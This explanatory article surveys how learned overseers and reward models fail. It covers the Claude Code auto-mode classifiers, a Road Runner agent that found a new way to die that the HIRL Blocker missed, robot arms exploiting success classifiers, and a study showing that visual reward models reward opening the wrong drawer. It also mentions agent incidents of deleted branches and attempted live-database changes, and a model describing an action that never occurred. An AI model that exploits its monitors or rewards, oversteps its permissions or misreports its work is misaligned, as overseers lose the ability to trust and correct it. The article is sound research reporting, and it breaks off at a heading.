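Designers of a tool for everyday work may accept more missed harmful actions in exchange for fewer false alarms. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in its auto mode Anthropic uses classifiers instead of the user to approve the agent's actions. Earlier incidents had included deleted code branches and attempted changes to a live database. In Anthropic's tests of this mode, summarised by gu-log (2026), the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Adding the second stage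 cut false alarms to 0.4%, or about 40 actions instead of 850, but raised misses to 17%, or about nine of the 52 cases.

Human approval has weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic suggests that approving them can become a habit.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

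In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. Researchers already knew that agents learn to die on purpose in this game. An agent that dies at the right moment on Level 1 repeats part of the level and scores more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. A Blocker that prevented every death on Level 1 would remove this exploit.

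With the first Blocker that Saunders and colleagues describe in detail, deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, however, the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker still prevented the usual exploit, but the agent had found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed there because this position looks so different from the others. An earlier Blocker had failed on different examples.

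The agent could learn to exploit the Blocker's mistakes without knowing that the Blocker existed. Its actions were partly random, so it tried many ways of dying over millions of frames. When it found one that the Blocker missed, the extra points reinforced that behavior, just as undeserved rewards could teach a robot to leave a peg on the rim of its hole.

The early spikes had a different cause. Reward fell whenever deaths rose, so the agent was not gaining from those misses. Saunders and colleagues could tell the two causes apart because the game itself records points and lives. In most real tasks, only audits could provide such a record.

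To repair the Blocker, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train it, then retrained it. The agent then died about once every 10,000 frames, compared with once every 500 before the repair and once every 200 with no oversight. At that rate, it would still die about 1,600 times over 16 million frames.

Such a large improvement from so little work suggests that wrong labels contributed to the Blocker's misses. But wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because the training frames included no deaths in the top right-hand corner. Those frames came from the agent's first hours of play, long before it discovered it could die there.

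Another approach is to make learning less sensitive to inconsistent interventions. *GAINS* (2026) estimates the whole range of rewards that may follow an action, instead of only the average, and favors actions whose worst outcomes are still good. In simulation and on two real robots, it trained more efficiently and with less unsafe exploration than existing methods that learn from interventions.

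### Why penalties alone didn't prevent catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues compared HIRL with agents that also started under human oversight but were afterwards only penalised for catastrophes, not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in an episode, so no reward gained by causing a catastrophe could outweigh it. In Space Invaders, the penalty could not be that large because the learning algorithm limited every reward to 1 or −1. The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not seem to be falling to zero in any of the games.

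To find out why a HIRL agent in Pong kept proposing catastrophic actions even though the Blocker stopped each one, they counted how often it did so. One possible cause was that the agent normally picks its actions at random, with probabilities set by its policy. Another was that it was still learning. They turned off the randomness and the learning in turn.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
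|---|---|---|
| Actions picked at random from the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action always taken | 0.079 | 0 |

Random action selection can't be the main cause of the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions, because the agent made even more attempts when it always took its most probable action. With learning switched off, the attempts became rarer or stopped. While learning continued, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten, even after the agent had mastered the game.

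Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from old data as it trains on new data. Once an agent avoids catastrophes, its recent experience includes almost none of them. Further training can then change the network's estimates for those situations without any new penalty to correct them. Eventually the agent tries the bad action again, is penalised and relearns to avoid it. The Pong test fits this explanation, but switching off learning would also stop any other kind of drift.

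Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They built a simple game in which a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. A standard agent soon learned to stay safe, but with further training it switched to always walking uphill and fell again.

The agent still forgets and proposes the forbidden action from time to time, but the Blocker prevents the consequences. The Blocker can't forget because its training has ended.

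Lipton and colleagues instead improved the penalty. They trained a "fear model" to estimate the probability $F(s)$ that a state $s$ would lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, and subtracted $\lambda F(s)$ from the value of reaching that state, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They kept dangerous states in a permanent store and drew half of the model's training examples from it. The agent has to cause catastrophes to fill this store, whereas HIRL is designed to avoid them.

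In the hill game, agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, the fear model reduced catastrophes in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it raised the score and left the number of deaths about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have traded deaths for points. A Blocker prevents that trade whenever it detects the danger, because it stops the action instead of adding a penalty that points can outweigh.

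*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) finds that current safe methods still tend to forget a great deal when conditions change, while methods designed to prevent forgetting often compromise safety. To reduce forgetting, some systems store dangerous experience separately or for longer. *Look Before You Leap* (2021), which builds on HIRL, divides the agent's stored experience into safe and unsafe parts and uses several Blockers, whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. *FAITH* (2026) trains its safety filter separately from the agent's policy and keeps old unsafe examples for that training.

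### The cost of labelling rare catastrophes

Using a Blocker takes much less human time than constant oversight. In a shorter version of *Trial without Error* (2018), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues report that a person labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in 4 hours. They estimate that watching all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At the same labelling rate it would have taken 500 hours, so their estimate may count only every fourth frame, when the agent chooses an action.

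Even 4 hours was enough only because the agents kept trying to cause catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time $C$ as

$$C = t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to label one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough. The total is about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

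After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the overseer had started with an agent this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8\ \text{s}\times 100{,}000\times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000\ \text{s},$$

or about 110 days without a break. Nothing about the Blocker's task would have changed. The safer agent is dearer to label because the overseer must watch 600 times as many harmless actions for each useful example. Working faster would help only so much. At 0.1 seconds per label, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the human limit, the job would still take two weeks.

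The penalties can make examples scarcer. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. After the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples for all three would take 70 hours. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

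Some catastrophes also become possible only late in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent at the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the human oversight would take a year or more, and concluded that their version of HIRL would not scale to such games.

### Later attempts to save human time

One of their proposed remedies was to seek out catastrophes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* when testing finished agents in simulation. They trained a failure predictor on data from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often, and used it to pick difficult starting conditions. For a simulated humanoid, random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find a fall, while their method needed 33.

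The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar ways. That is probably true for the forbidden zone in Pong. In Road Runner, the new exploit appeared only after 16 million frames, so a predictor trained on early failures might have missed it too.

Another remedy is to call the person back only when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that this, or a Blocker trained in advance, would be better than having someone watch all the time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, both the rate of questions and the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor can approach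 zero.

The proof assumes that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent can then ask for help whenever its situation is too different from those it has already asked about. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develops this rule further. In Road Runner, the rule would have helped only if the top corner had counted as unfamiliar under its measure of similarity.

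A general-purpose model might replace the human labels, but tests with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, have had mixed results. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used CLIP to compare views of a simulated car with descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. Adding CLIP's scores to training cut the share of catastrophic episodes from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest traffic, but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. A follow-up, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), found that a CLIP safety score mainly measured how closely the image resembled the scene in the descriptions, a racing car on a track. The score changed more before collisions when obstacles were far away than when they were near. A Blocker needs a score that changes more when obstacles are near, because it must recognise the moment just before an accident.

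Automated interventions have worked better on real robot arms, although there they usually aim to rescue an attempt that is going badly. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect when a robot has stopped making progress and to move it back to a more promising position. Like the Blocker, the model intervenes when a score passes a fixed threshold. Over five tasks, people controlled the robot for 14.6% of the training steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL, a method that relies on human corrections. Average success rose from 81% to 88%.

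UniIntervene trains its intervention model before the robot starts learning and then keeps it fixed, so the model can become outdated as the robot's policy changes. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) keeps training the intervention model alongside the robot. It also makes the robot work without help at regular intervals to measure what it can currently do alone. On a slightly different set of five tasks, people controlled the robot for 0.77% of steps, compared with 18.84% for UniIntervene and 54.03% for HIL-SERL. Automated help still accounted for more than half of all steps. A person could override the robot at any time and did so mainly early in training, when the inexperienced policy could enter unsafe states.

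## Success classifiers as rewards in robot manipulation

The Blocker cut an agent's reward when it detected a violation. Robot arms usually learn instead from image classifiers that detect success, so a false positive rewards a failed attempt. Since 2018, researchers have tried several ways to address false positives, which differ greatly in how much labelling people must do.

Simpler rewards don't always work. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh, Yang and colleagues trained an arm to drape a cloth over a box. For comparison, they tried a reward based only on the gripper's position. The gripper moved in a straight line to the right place but did not drape the cloth over the box. Only the camera images showed the state of the cloth.

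### From a probability to a reward

A success classifier takes an image $s$ and estimates the probability that it shows a finished task. A common choice of reward is the logarithm of that probability:

$$r(s)=\log p(\text{success}\mid s)$$

The reward is 0 when the classifier is certain of success, −4.6 when the probability is 1%, and −9.2 when it is 0.01%, so raising the probability from 0.01% to 1% adds as much reward as raising it from 1% to 100%. This helps a robot that is still far from finishing, as long as the probability rises gradually on the way to the goal. Neural networks tend to switch abruptly between predicting failure and success, so Singh and colleagues smoothed their classifier by training it on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. This helped a lot in two of their three simulated tasks and slightly hurt performance in the third.

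Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, worked out what a robot maximises when it adds up these rewards over an episode. If $p_t$ is the probability of success at step $t$, then

$$\sum_t \log p_t=\log\prod_t p_t .$$

If the steps are independent, the product is the probability of success at every single step. That suits a robot that has to keep its balance, but not one that has to throw a block at a target once. For such tasks, Fu and colleagues used the probability of success at least once, which they calculated backwards from the end of the episode:

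$$Q_t=\log\left(p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{Q_{t+1}}\right)$$

The at-least-once formula adds the chance of success now to the chance of failing now but succeeding later. If the success probabilities over three steps are 1%, 1% and 90%, the log probability of succeeding at every step is −9.3, while that of succeeding at least once is −0.1. In a simulated throwing task, the block's closest distance to the target averaged 0.25 units with the at-least-once reward and 0.36 with the every-step reward.

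### Failures the classifier has never seen

A classifier's scores are unreliable for images that differ greatly from its training images, and reinforcement learning steers the robot towards states whose images happen to score highly. For example, an arm learning to push a mug onto a coaster might stop with the mug just in front of the coaster, where the two overlap in the camera's view. According to Singh and colleagues, this risk depends strongly on the examples of failure. Collecting them in advance would prevent the robot from exploiting the classifier only if they covered every unsuccessful state the robot could reach.

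Fu and colleagues tested a classifier trained on user-supplied examples of success and a poor set of failures, which came from a robot moving at random and seldom getting near the goal. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a point 3 metres away. After training on this classifier's scores, it finished an average of 2.7 metres from the goal with the every-step reward and 3.9 metres away with the at-least-once reward, farther than where it had started. The reward failed, but the distances don't show why. The robot may have found high-scoring states away from the goal, or the scores may have given it too little guidance.

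### The robot's own states as examples of failure

Fu and colleagues proposed variational inverse control with events (VICE), which keeps updating the classifier. The robot first acts with its current policy and stores the states it visits. The classifier then learns to separate the user's examples of success from these stored states, all of which count as failures. The policy trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. If the robot has learned to leave a peg on the rim of its hole, the classifier will train on many images of this as failures in the next round and score them lower.

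The classifier has a special form:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s,a)$ is the part the classifier learns. The reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $\log p(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The first term serves as the log-probability reward. The second term, $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, which encourages the robot to keep exploring.

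Fu and colleagues compared VICE with the fixed classifier and with a true success signal, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs with the every-step reward. VICE did about equally well with the at-least-once reward.

| Simulated task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
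| Walking on four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE did better than the true signal in two tasks, although the true signal made no errors. Part of this advantage arises because VICE can reward the robot for getting closer to the goal region. The true signal is 0 outside that region, so a robot that never reaches it learns nothing. VICE's lead over the fixed classifier is stronger evidence that the added failures helped, because the fixed classifier also gave graded rewards.

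VICE needs no labeled failures, but the user must supply many examples of success. Fu and colleagues used 500 for the walking robot, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for the pushing arm. These are easy to produce in a simulator, but a person with a real arm would have to arrange and photograph the objects. Singh and colleagues add that the original VICE needs millions of steps of experience, which may be impractical on a real robot.

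### When successes count as failures

VICE labels every state the robot visits as a failure, including its successes. This hardly matters at first, when the robot almost never succeeds. But suppose that a share $k$ of its states are successes that look just like the user's examples, and that an ordinary classifier trains on equal numbers of user examples and robot states. The best score it can give a successful state is then

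$$D=\frac{1}{1+k}.$$

The score is close to 1 at the start of training, 0.67 when half the robot's states are successes, and 0.5 when all of them are. Genuine failures still score near zero, so the fall isn't harmful in itself. But as the share of successes, $k$, approaches 1, hardly any failures remain in the training data. The classifier can then improve only by learning irrelevant differences between the two sets of images, such as the lighting when the user took the photographs. The reward for a success may then depend on such details and can fall as low as the reward for a failure.

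*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in a closely related method. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's episodes from the agent's, and the agent receives a higher reward when its episodes resemble the expert's. The agents moved around a simulated grid and followed written instructions, such as to put a green ball next to a red key.

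To isolate the effect of the wrong labels, Żołna and colleagues used the simulator's record of success to remove successful episodes from the classifier's examples of failure. The agent never received this record as a reward. The table gives success rates for the smallest sets of demonstrations, which contained roughly 2,000 to 5,500 episodes.

| Treatment of the agent's episodes | Go to an object | Pick up an object | Put one object next to another |
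|---|---|---|---|
| All count as failures | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| Successes removed | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Paired with wrong instructions | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Removing the mislabelled successes raised the success rate by about 38 to 47 percentage points. With 64 times as many demonstrations, the gain was only 1.0 to 2.5 points. Robot projects rarely have that many demonstrations, so the results for small sets are probably more relevant to them. Still, these results come from a grid world, which is much simpler than camera images of a real workbench.

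Removing the successes requires a reliable record of them, and a robot with such a record wouldn't need a classifier. Żołna and colleagues therefore also tried pairing each of the agent's episodes with a randomly chosen wrong instruction. An episode in which the agent walked to a yellow key is almost certainly a failure if the instruction was to pick up a box. They combined this with a second classifier that learned to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. The combination worked well in all three tasks, but it needs a range of instructions, so they had to add other tasks to the training of an agent that had only one.

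Leaving out the agent's episodes entirely carries a risk. In another variant, the classifier was trained only on demonstrations, each paired with either the right or the wrong instruction. On the hardest task, with the largest set of demonstrations, the agent succeeded in 53.1% of episodes, compared with 94.9% when all the agent's episodes counted as failures. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the agent exploited the classifier. Adding the second classifier raised the success rate to 99.6%.

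An earlier method, AGILE, excludes the highest-scoring states from its examples of failure because many are probably successes. But states that exploit the classifier also score highly, so AGILE may exclude those too. A person can distinguish them from real successes by looking at the image.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring images

Singh and colleagues used such human judgements to train a real arm. At fixed intervals, their program shows a person the highest-scoring image since the last question, and the person answers whether it shows a success. This worked better than the common method of selecting the images the program is least certain of. The aim was to find the false alarms a robot could exploit, which always have high scores.

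The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. For each task, the user supplied 80 images of success. The user then answered 25 questions about the mug, 50 about the cloth and 75 about the book, so each task took 105 to 155 labels in total. Training took between 90 minutes and four hours. Singh and colleagues tested this way of asking questions with both an ordinary classifier and a version of VICE that needs far less practice because it learns from all stored experience.

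| Source of the reward | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier with questions | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials. A robot with a true success rate of 75% would still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so a score of 100% doesn't show near-perfect reliability. The difference from the fixed classifier is far too large to come from chance in the trials. But the fixed classifier's failures may not all be due to exploitation. In a simulated door-opening task, it failed in nearly every run, but so did a reward based on true success.

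In the combined method, a "no" answer adds nothing, because VICE already treats every stored image as a failure. The questions help mainly through "yes" answers, which add examples of success and offset some of the successes mislabelled as failures. The correction is only partial, because the published procedure doesn't remove an image from the stored failures after a "yes".

The book task also shows an advantage of classifiers over a single picture of the goal. The shelf had several free slots, and the user's examples showed books in different slots. The robot usually chose the nearest one, whereas a single goal picture would have made it use the same slot wherever it started.

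### Hard negatives collected before training

A person can also look for likely false alarms before the robot starts to practise. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an open-source software package for training real robots, lets users choose between a fixed classifier, VICE and a hand-written reward. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, HIL-SERL, which relies on fixed classifiers for nearly all its tasks. The tasks include assembling a computer, furniture and a car dashboard.

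One of these tasks was to push a memory card fully into its slot on a circuit board. To train a classifier, an operator typically steers the arm through about ten short attempts and clicks a button when the task is complete. This takes around five minutes and yields about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. For the memory card, the team also recorded extra images of cases the classifier was likely to get wrong. The classifier was a small network added to a network already trained on ordinary photographs. It used images from two cameras on the robot's wrist and was 97% accurate.

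The arm then learned from 20 demonstrations and 1.5 hours of training, during which a person could take over and correct it. It received a reward of 1 when the classifier detected success and 0 otherwise. Because later rewards counted for less, this also favoured speed. The finished policy inserted the card in all 100 test trials and took 4.8 seconds on average. A policy trained to imitate a similar amount of human data succeeded in 29% of trials and took 8.3 seconds.

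Because the classifier judges ten images a second, even 97% accuracy could let many failed attempts earn a reward. If each image of a failed attempt had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, an attempt that ran for the full 100 images would have a 95% chance of earning at least one undeserved reward. The robot could hardly have learned so well under those conditions, so false alarms were probably much rarer or limited to a few situations. The accuracy figure can't confirm this because it doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

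The results showed no sign of exploitation. The computer started up after the robot completed the whole assembly, which is evidence of success that doesn't depend on any classifier. Human guidance probably helped prevent exploitation. Luo and colleagues mapped the arm's positions during training and found that they became concentrated around the demonstrations and corrections, so the robot spent much of its time in situations like those in the classifier's training images. Training was also short, at about 32,000 steps, while the Road Runner agent played 16 million frames before its deaths surged.

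The robot also needed human guidance to learn the task. With the same kind of reward but no demonstrations or corrections, it never inserted the card. It succeeded in 48% of trials when given 200 demonstrations but no corrections. Much of the human work was therefore in addition to the five minutes of labelling, since someone also had to give demonstrations and supervise the training.

Luo and colleagues report 100% success in their other tasks too, with classifier accuracies between 95% and 99%. Rewards were automatic in every task except one, in which the robot used a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower and a person labelled the result of each attempt. At 20 steps per attempt and 10,000 steps in total, that comes to about 500 labels.

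Johannsmeier and Narang later used HIL-SERL as the baseline for PAKT, their system for training insertion tasks. On their robot, the baseline inserted memory cards in 88% of trials, averaged over five training runs. A better motion controller raised the average to 99%, and it was 98% when the operator also guided the arm by hand instead of with a 3D mouse. For inserting a busbar, an electrical connector, the new controller raised success from 85% to 98%, but each controller was tested in only one training run. All versions used the same method to produce the reward, so the baseline's lower scores probably came from its motion controller.

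Each PAKT classifier uses 4,500 labelled images, nearly four times as many as HIL-SERL typically uses. Johannsmeier and Narang didn't train a robot without the hard negatives, so it is unknown how much they helped. Reward models meant for many tasks, such as *Robometer*, don't require new labelled images for each task, but they can also misjudge some situations.

### Trusting the classifier only when it is nearly certain

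Vats, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery Chaining*, set the classifier's threshold high without leaving more successes unrewarded, because they could check success another way when the classifier was unsure. They trained simulated arms to recover from mistakes, such as bumping a box against a shelf. The arm already had fixed programs for picking up, moving and placing objects, and the new policy had to bring it into a position from which one of them could finish the task.

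When the policy hands over to a program, the simulator can run the rest of the task and check whether it succeeds. This gives a correct reward but takes a lot of computing time. In a faster version, a classifier learns from earlier checks to predict the result. If it predicts success with high confidence, the policy receives its reward immediately. Otherwise the simulator runs the check, so the policy still receives its reward if the classifier misses a success, but only after the extra computation.

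Two rules limit undeserved rewards. The program uses a classifier only while its measured precision is at least 95%, and it runs the full check on a random 20% of the cases where the classifier is confident. Out of 1,000 confident predictions, about 800 would earn a reward without a check. At exactly 95% precision, about 40 of those rewards would be undeserved. The random checks also provide new training data, so the classifier can adapt as the policy's behaviour changes.

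The faster version needed less practice in two of the three tasks. In the task of placing a box on a shelf, its final recovery rate was similar to that of the version that always ran the full check. The table shows overall success rates for the full-check version and two alternatives.

| Recovery method | Bread into a bin | Box onto a shelf | Box onto a cluttered shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 51% | 38% |
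| Reward from a fixed classifier | 76% | 56% | 43% |
| Handover to fixed programs, with full checks | 90% | 83% | 57% |

The fixed classifier was trained on 200 to 300 runs of the ordinary programs, and the policy trained with it soon stopped improving. Vats and colleagues blame the classifier's narrow training data, which can cause it to miss successes as well as report false ones. In one case, their own policy pushed a tilted box deep into the shelf before starting the placing program, which then straightened the box against the back wall. The ordinary programs never started from that position, so a classifier trained only on their runs would probably have scored it as a failure.

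However, the comparison doesn't isolate the classifier's effect, because the fixed-classifier policy also couldn't hand over to the programs during training. A policy with the same basic movements and a true success signal did even worse, at 70%, 52% and 41%.

This method needs no human-labeled images, but Vats and colleagues had to design the failure detectors and the simulated tasks by hand. A policy trained in simulation recovered from 14 of 15 failures on a real arm: all ten with a box and a mustard bottle, and four of five with a can. Training directly on a real arm would be harder, because each full check would require physically finishing the task and measuring the result.

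## General-purpose visual reward models and the wrong drawer

A visual reward model can supply the reward for many tasks, unlike a success classifier trained for one. It takes a recording of a robot and a written instruction, and scores how well the robot carried out the instruction. RoboReward and Robometer, both from 2026, have each improved real robots' performance, but both give high scores to a robot that performs the right action on the wrong object. A simulated robot trained on either model's scores opened both the requested drawer and the wrong one more often.

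### Making failures out of successes

Both reward models started as vision-language models, which are neural networks that take in images and text and output text. To learn scoring, they needed recordings of both failures and successes. Robotics laboratories have shared about a million recordings, but most show a robot succeeding.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of successes into examples of failure in two ways. They kept the video but changed the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, so that the robot stops before it finishes. They added recordings of real successes and failures that people had scored, for a total of 45,072 training examples. The trained model scores each recording in whole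 numbers from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met).

Training on the artificial failures reduced the smaller RoboReward model's average error from 1.45 points to 0.85 on a test set that people had checked. The larger model's average error was 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models tested, but its error ranged from 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings to 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot handling a towel.

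*Robometer* trained a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many real failures. Progress in a failed attempt is hard to score, so the model also learned to predict which of two recorded attempts followed an instruction better. In some pairs, one recording showed a different task, and its correct progress score was zero. For each frame of a recording, the finished model estimates the robot's progress and the probability that the task is complete.

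*Robometer* tested how well its own model and RoboReward ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, in scenes that neither model had trained on. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Robometer scored 0.64 and the two versions of RoboReward scored 0.50 and 0.47. When trained without comparisons or failed attempts, Robometer scored 0.31.

### Results on real robots

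Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using rewards from three sources, including Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger version | 50% | 80% |
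| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still hanging in the air above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the attempt that left the drawer closed, Gemini described a firm grasp and a pull that had not happened.

On another robot arm, training with Robometer raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, while training with the smaller RoboReward raised it to 55%. *Robometer* attributes the difference to RoboReward's high scores for handling the wrong object, which ended episodes too early and reinforced the mistake.

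In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recordings it hadn't seen and the success of the policy trained on its scores. They concluded that this accuracy predicts well how useful a reward model will be, but *CriticHack*, from October 2026, describes a task in which it didn't.

### Training a robot to open the middle drawer

In *CriticHack*, a simulated robot arm is instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An episode is a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. It is a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer ends less open than that and the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The simulator measures both drawers exactly, but the reward model receives only eight camera images.

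The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it for 5,040 episodes with Robometer's final probability of success as the only reward. They repeated the experiment with RoboReward, with the procedure Robometer's developers recommend, and with the simulator's measurement of the middle drawer. The table gives the changes in percentage points over 512 test episodes.

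| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures | Upper drawer opened, whatever the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's probability of success | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| Robometer, recommended procedure | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| RoboReward, larger version | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose in every run with a learned reward. When the reward was the simulator's measurement, they rose by 1.6 points, which is small enough to be chance. All the runs used the same task, starting policy and learning algorithm, so the learned rewards must have caused the difference.

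Even the rise in success partly hides the problem, because a robot that opens both drawers counts as successful. Over eight training runs with Robometer, the robot also pulled out the upper drawer in about half of the additional successes, compared with about a quarter with the simulator's measurement.

The recommended procedure penalizes the robot for every step and ends the episode once Robometer's probability of success passes 0.6. In a related experiment with the same drawers, the probability passed this cut-off in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. It also did so earlier in the failures, after 236 steps on average instead of 295. Opening the wrong drawer therefore usually earned more reward than opening the right one.

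The researchers then ran the simulator-trained policies on a real arm with a matching cabinet, for 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0), a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. The robot was not trained during these trials. They show that behavior learned in simulation carries over to a real cabinet.

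### Recognising the action but not the object

The researchers rescored 3,584 recordings with different instructions to test whether Robometer's score depends on which drawer the instruction names. The table gives the average probability of success.

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
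| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer can distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, it gave the higher score to robots that had opened the middle one. RoboReward made the same mistake.

This is surprising, because both models had trained on recordings paired with the wrong instruction. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods. Changing the instruction teaches a model to tell tasks apart, but when a robot uses the wrong object or destination, the instruction stays the same and only one detail of the scene is wrong. They see a similar gap in another common method, playing successful videos backwards to represent lost progress. Real setbacks, such as dropping an object, don't look like a reversed video.

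*CriticHack* recommends adding hard negatives in which the robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene. It doesn't report training a reward model this way, so it's unknown how well this would work.

### How easy failures hide difficult ones

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of a reward model's accuracy. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

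On the starting policy's 512 episodes, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850, but against wrong-drawer failures alone its AUROC was only 0.539, barely better than chance. It was 0.914 against the other failures, most of which made little progress and were easy to recognise.

The overall value is an average of these two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures, or 17%, so

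$$0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914=0.850.$$

The overall AUROC would look respectable however badly Robometer scored the wrong-drawer failures, because there were so few of them. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every one of them higher than every success.

Something similar happened with a second starting policy, which *CriticHack* calls the warm start. It had already trained on scores from both reward models. Over 20,992 episodes from this policy and its later versions, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but against wrong-drawer failures it was 0.372, which is worse than chance. Of the 16 highest-scoring episodes, 13 were wrong-drawer failures.

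### Which outcomes become more common

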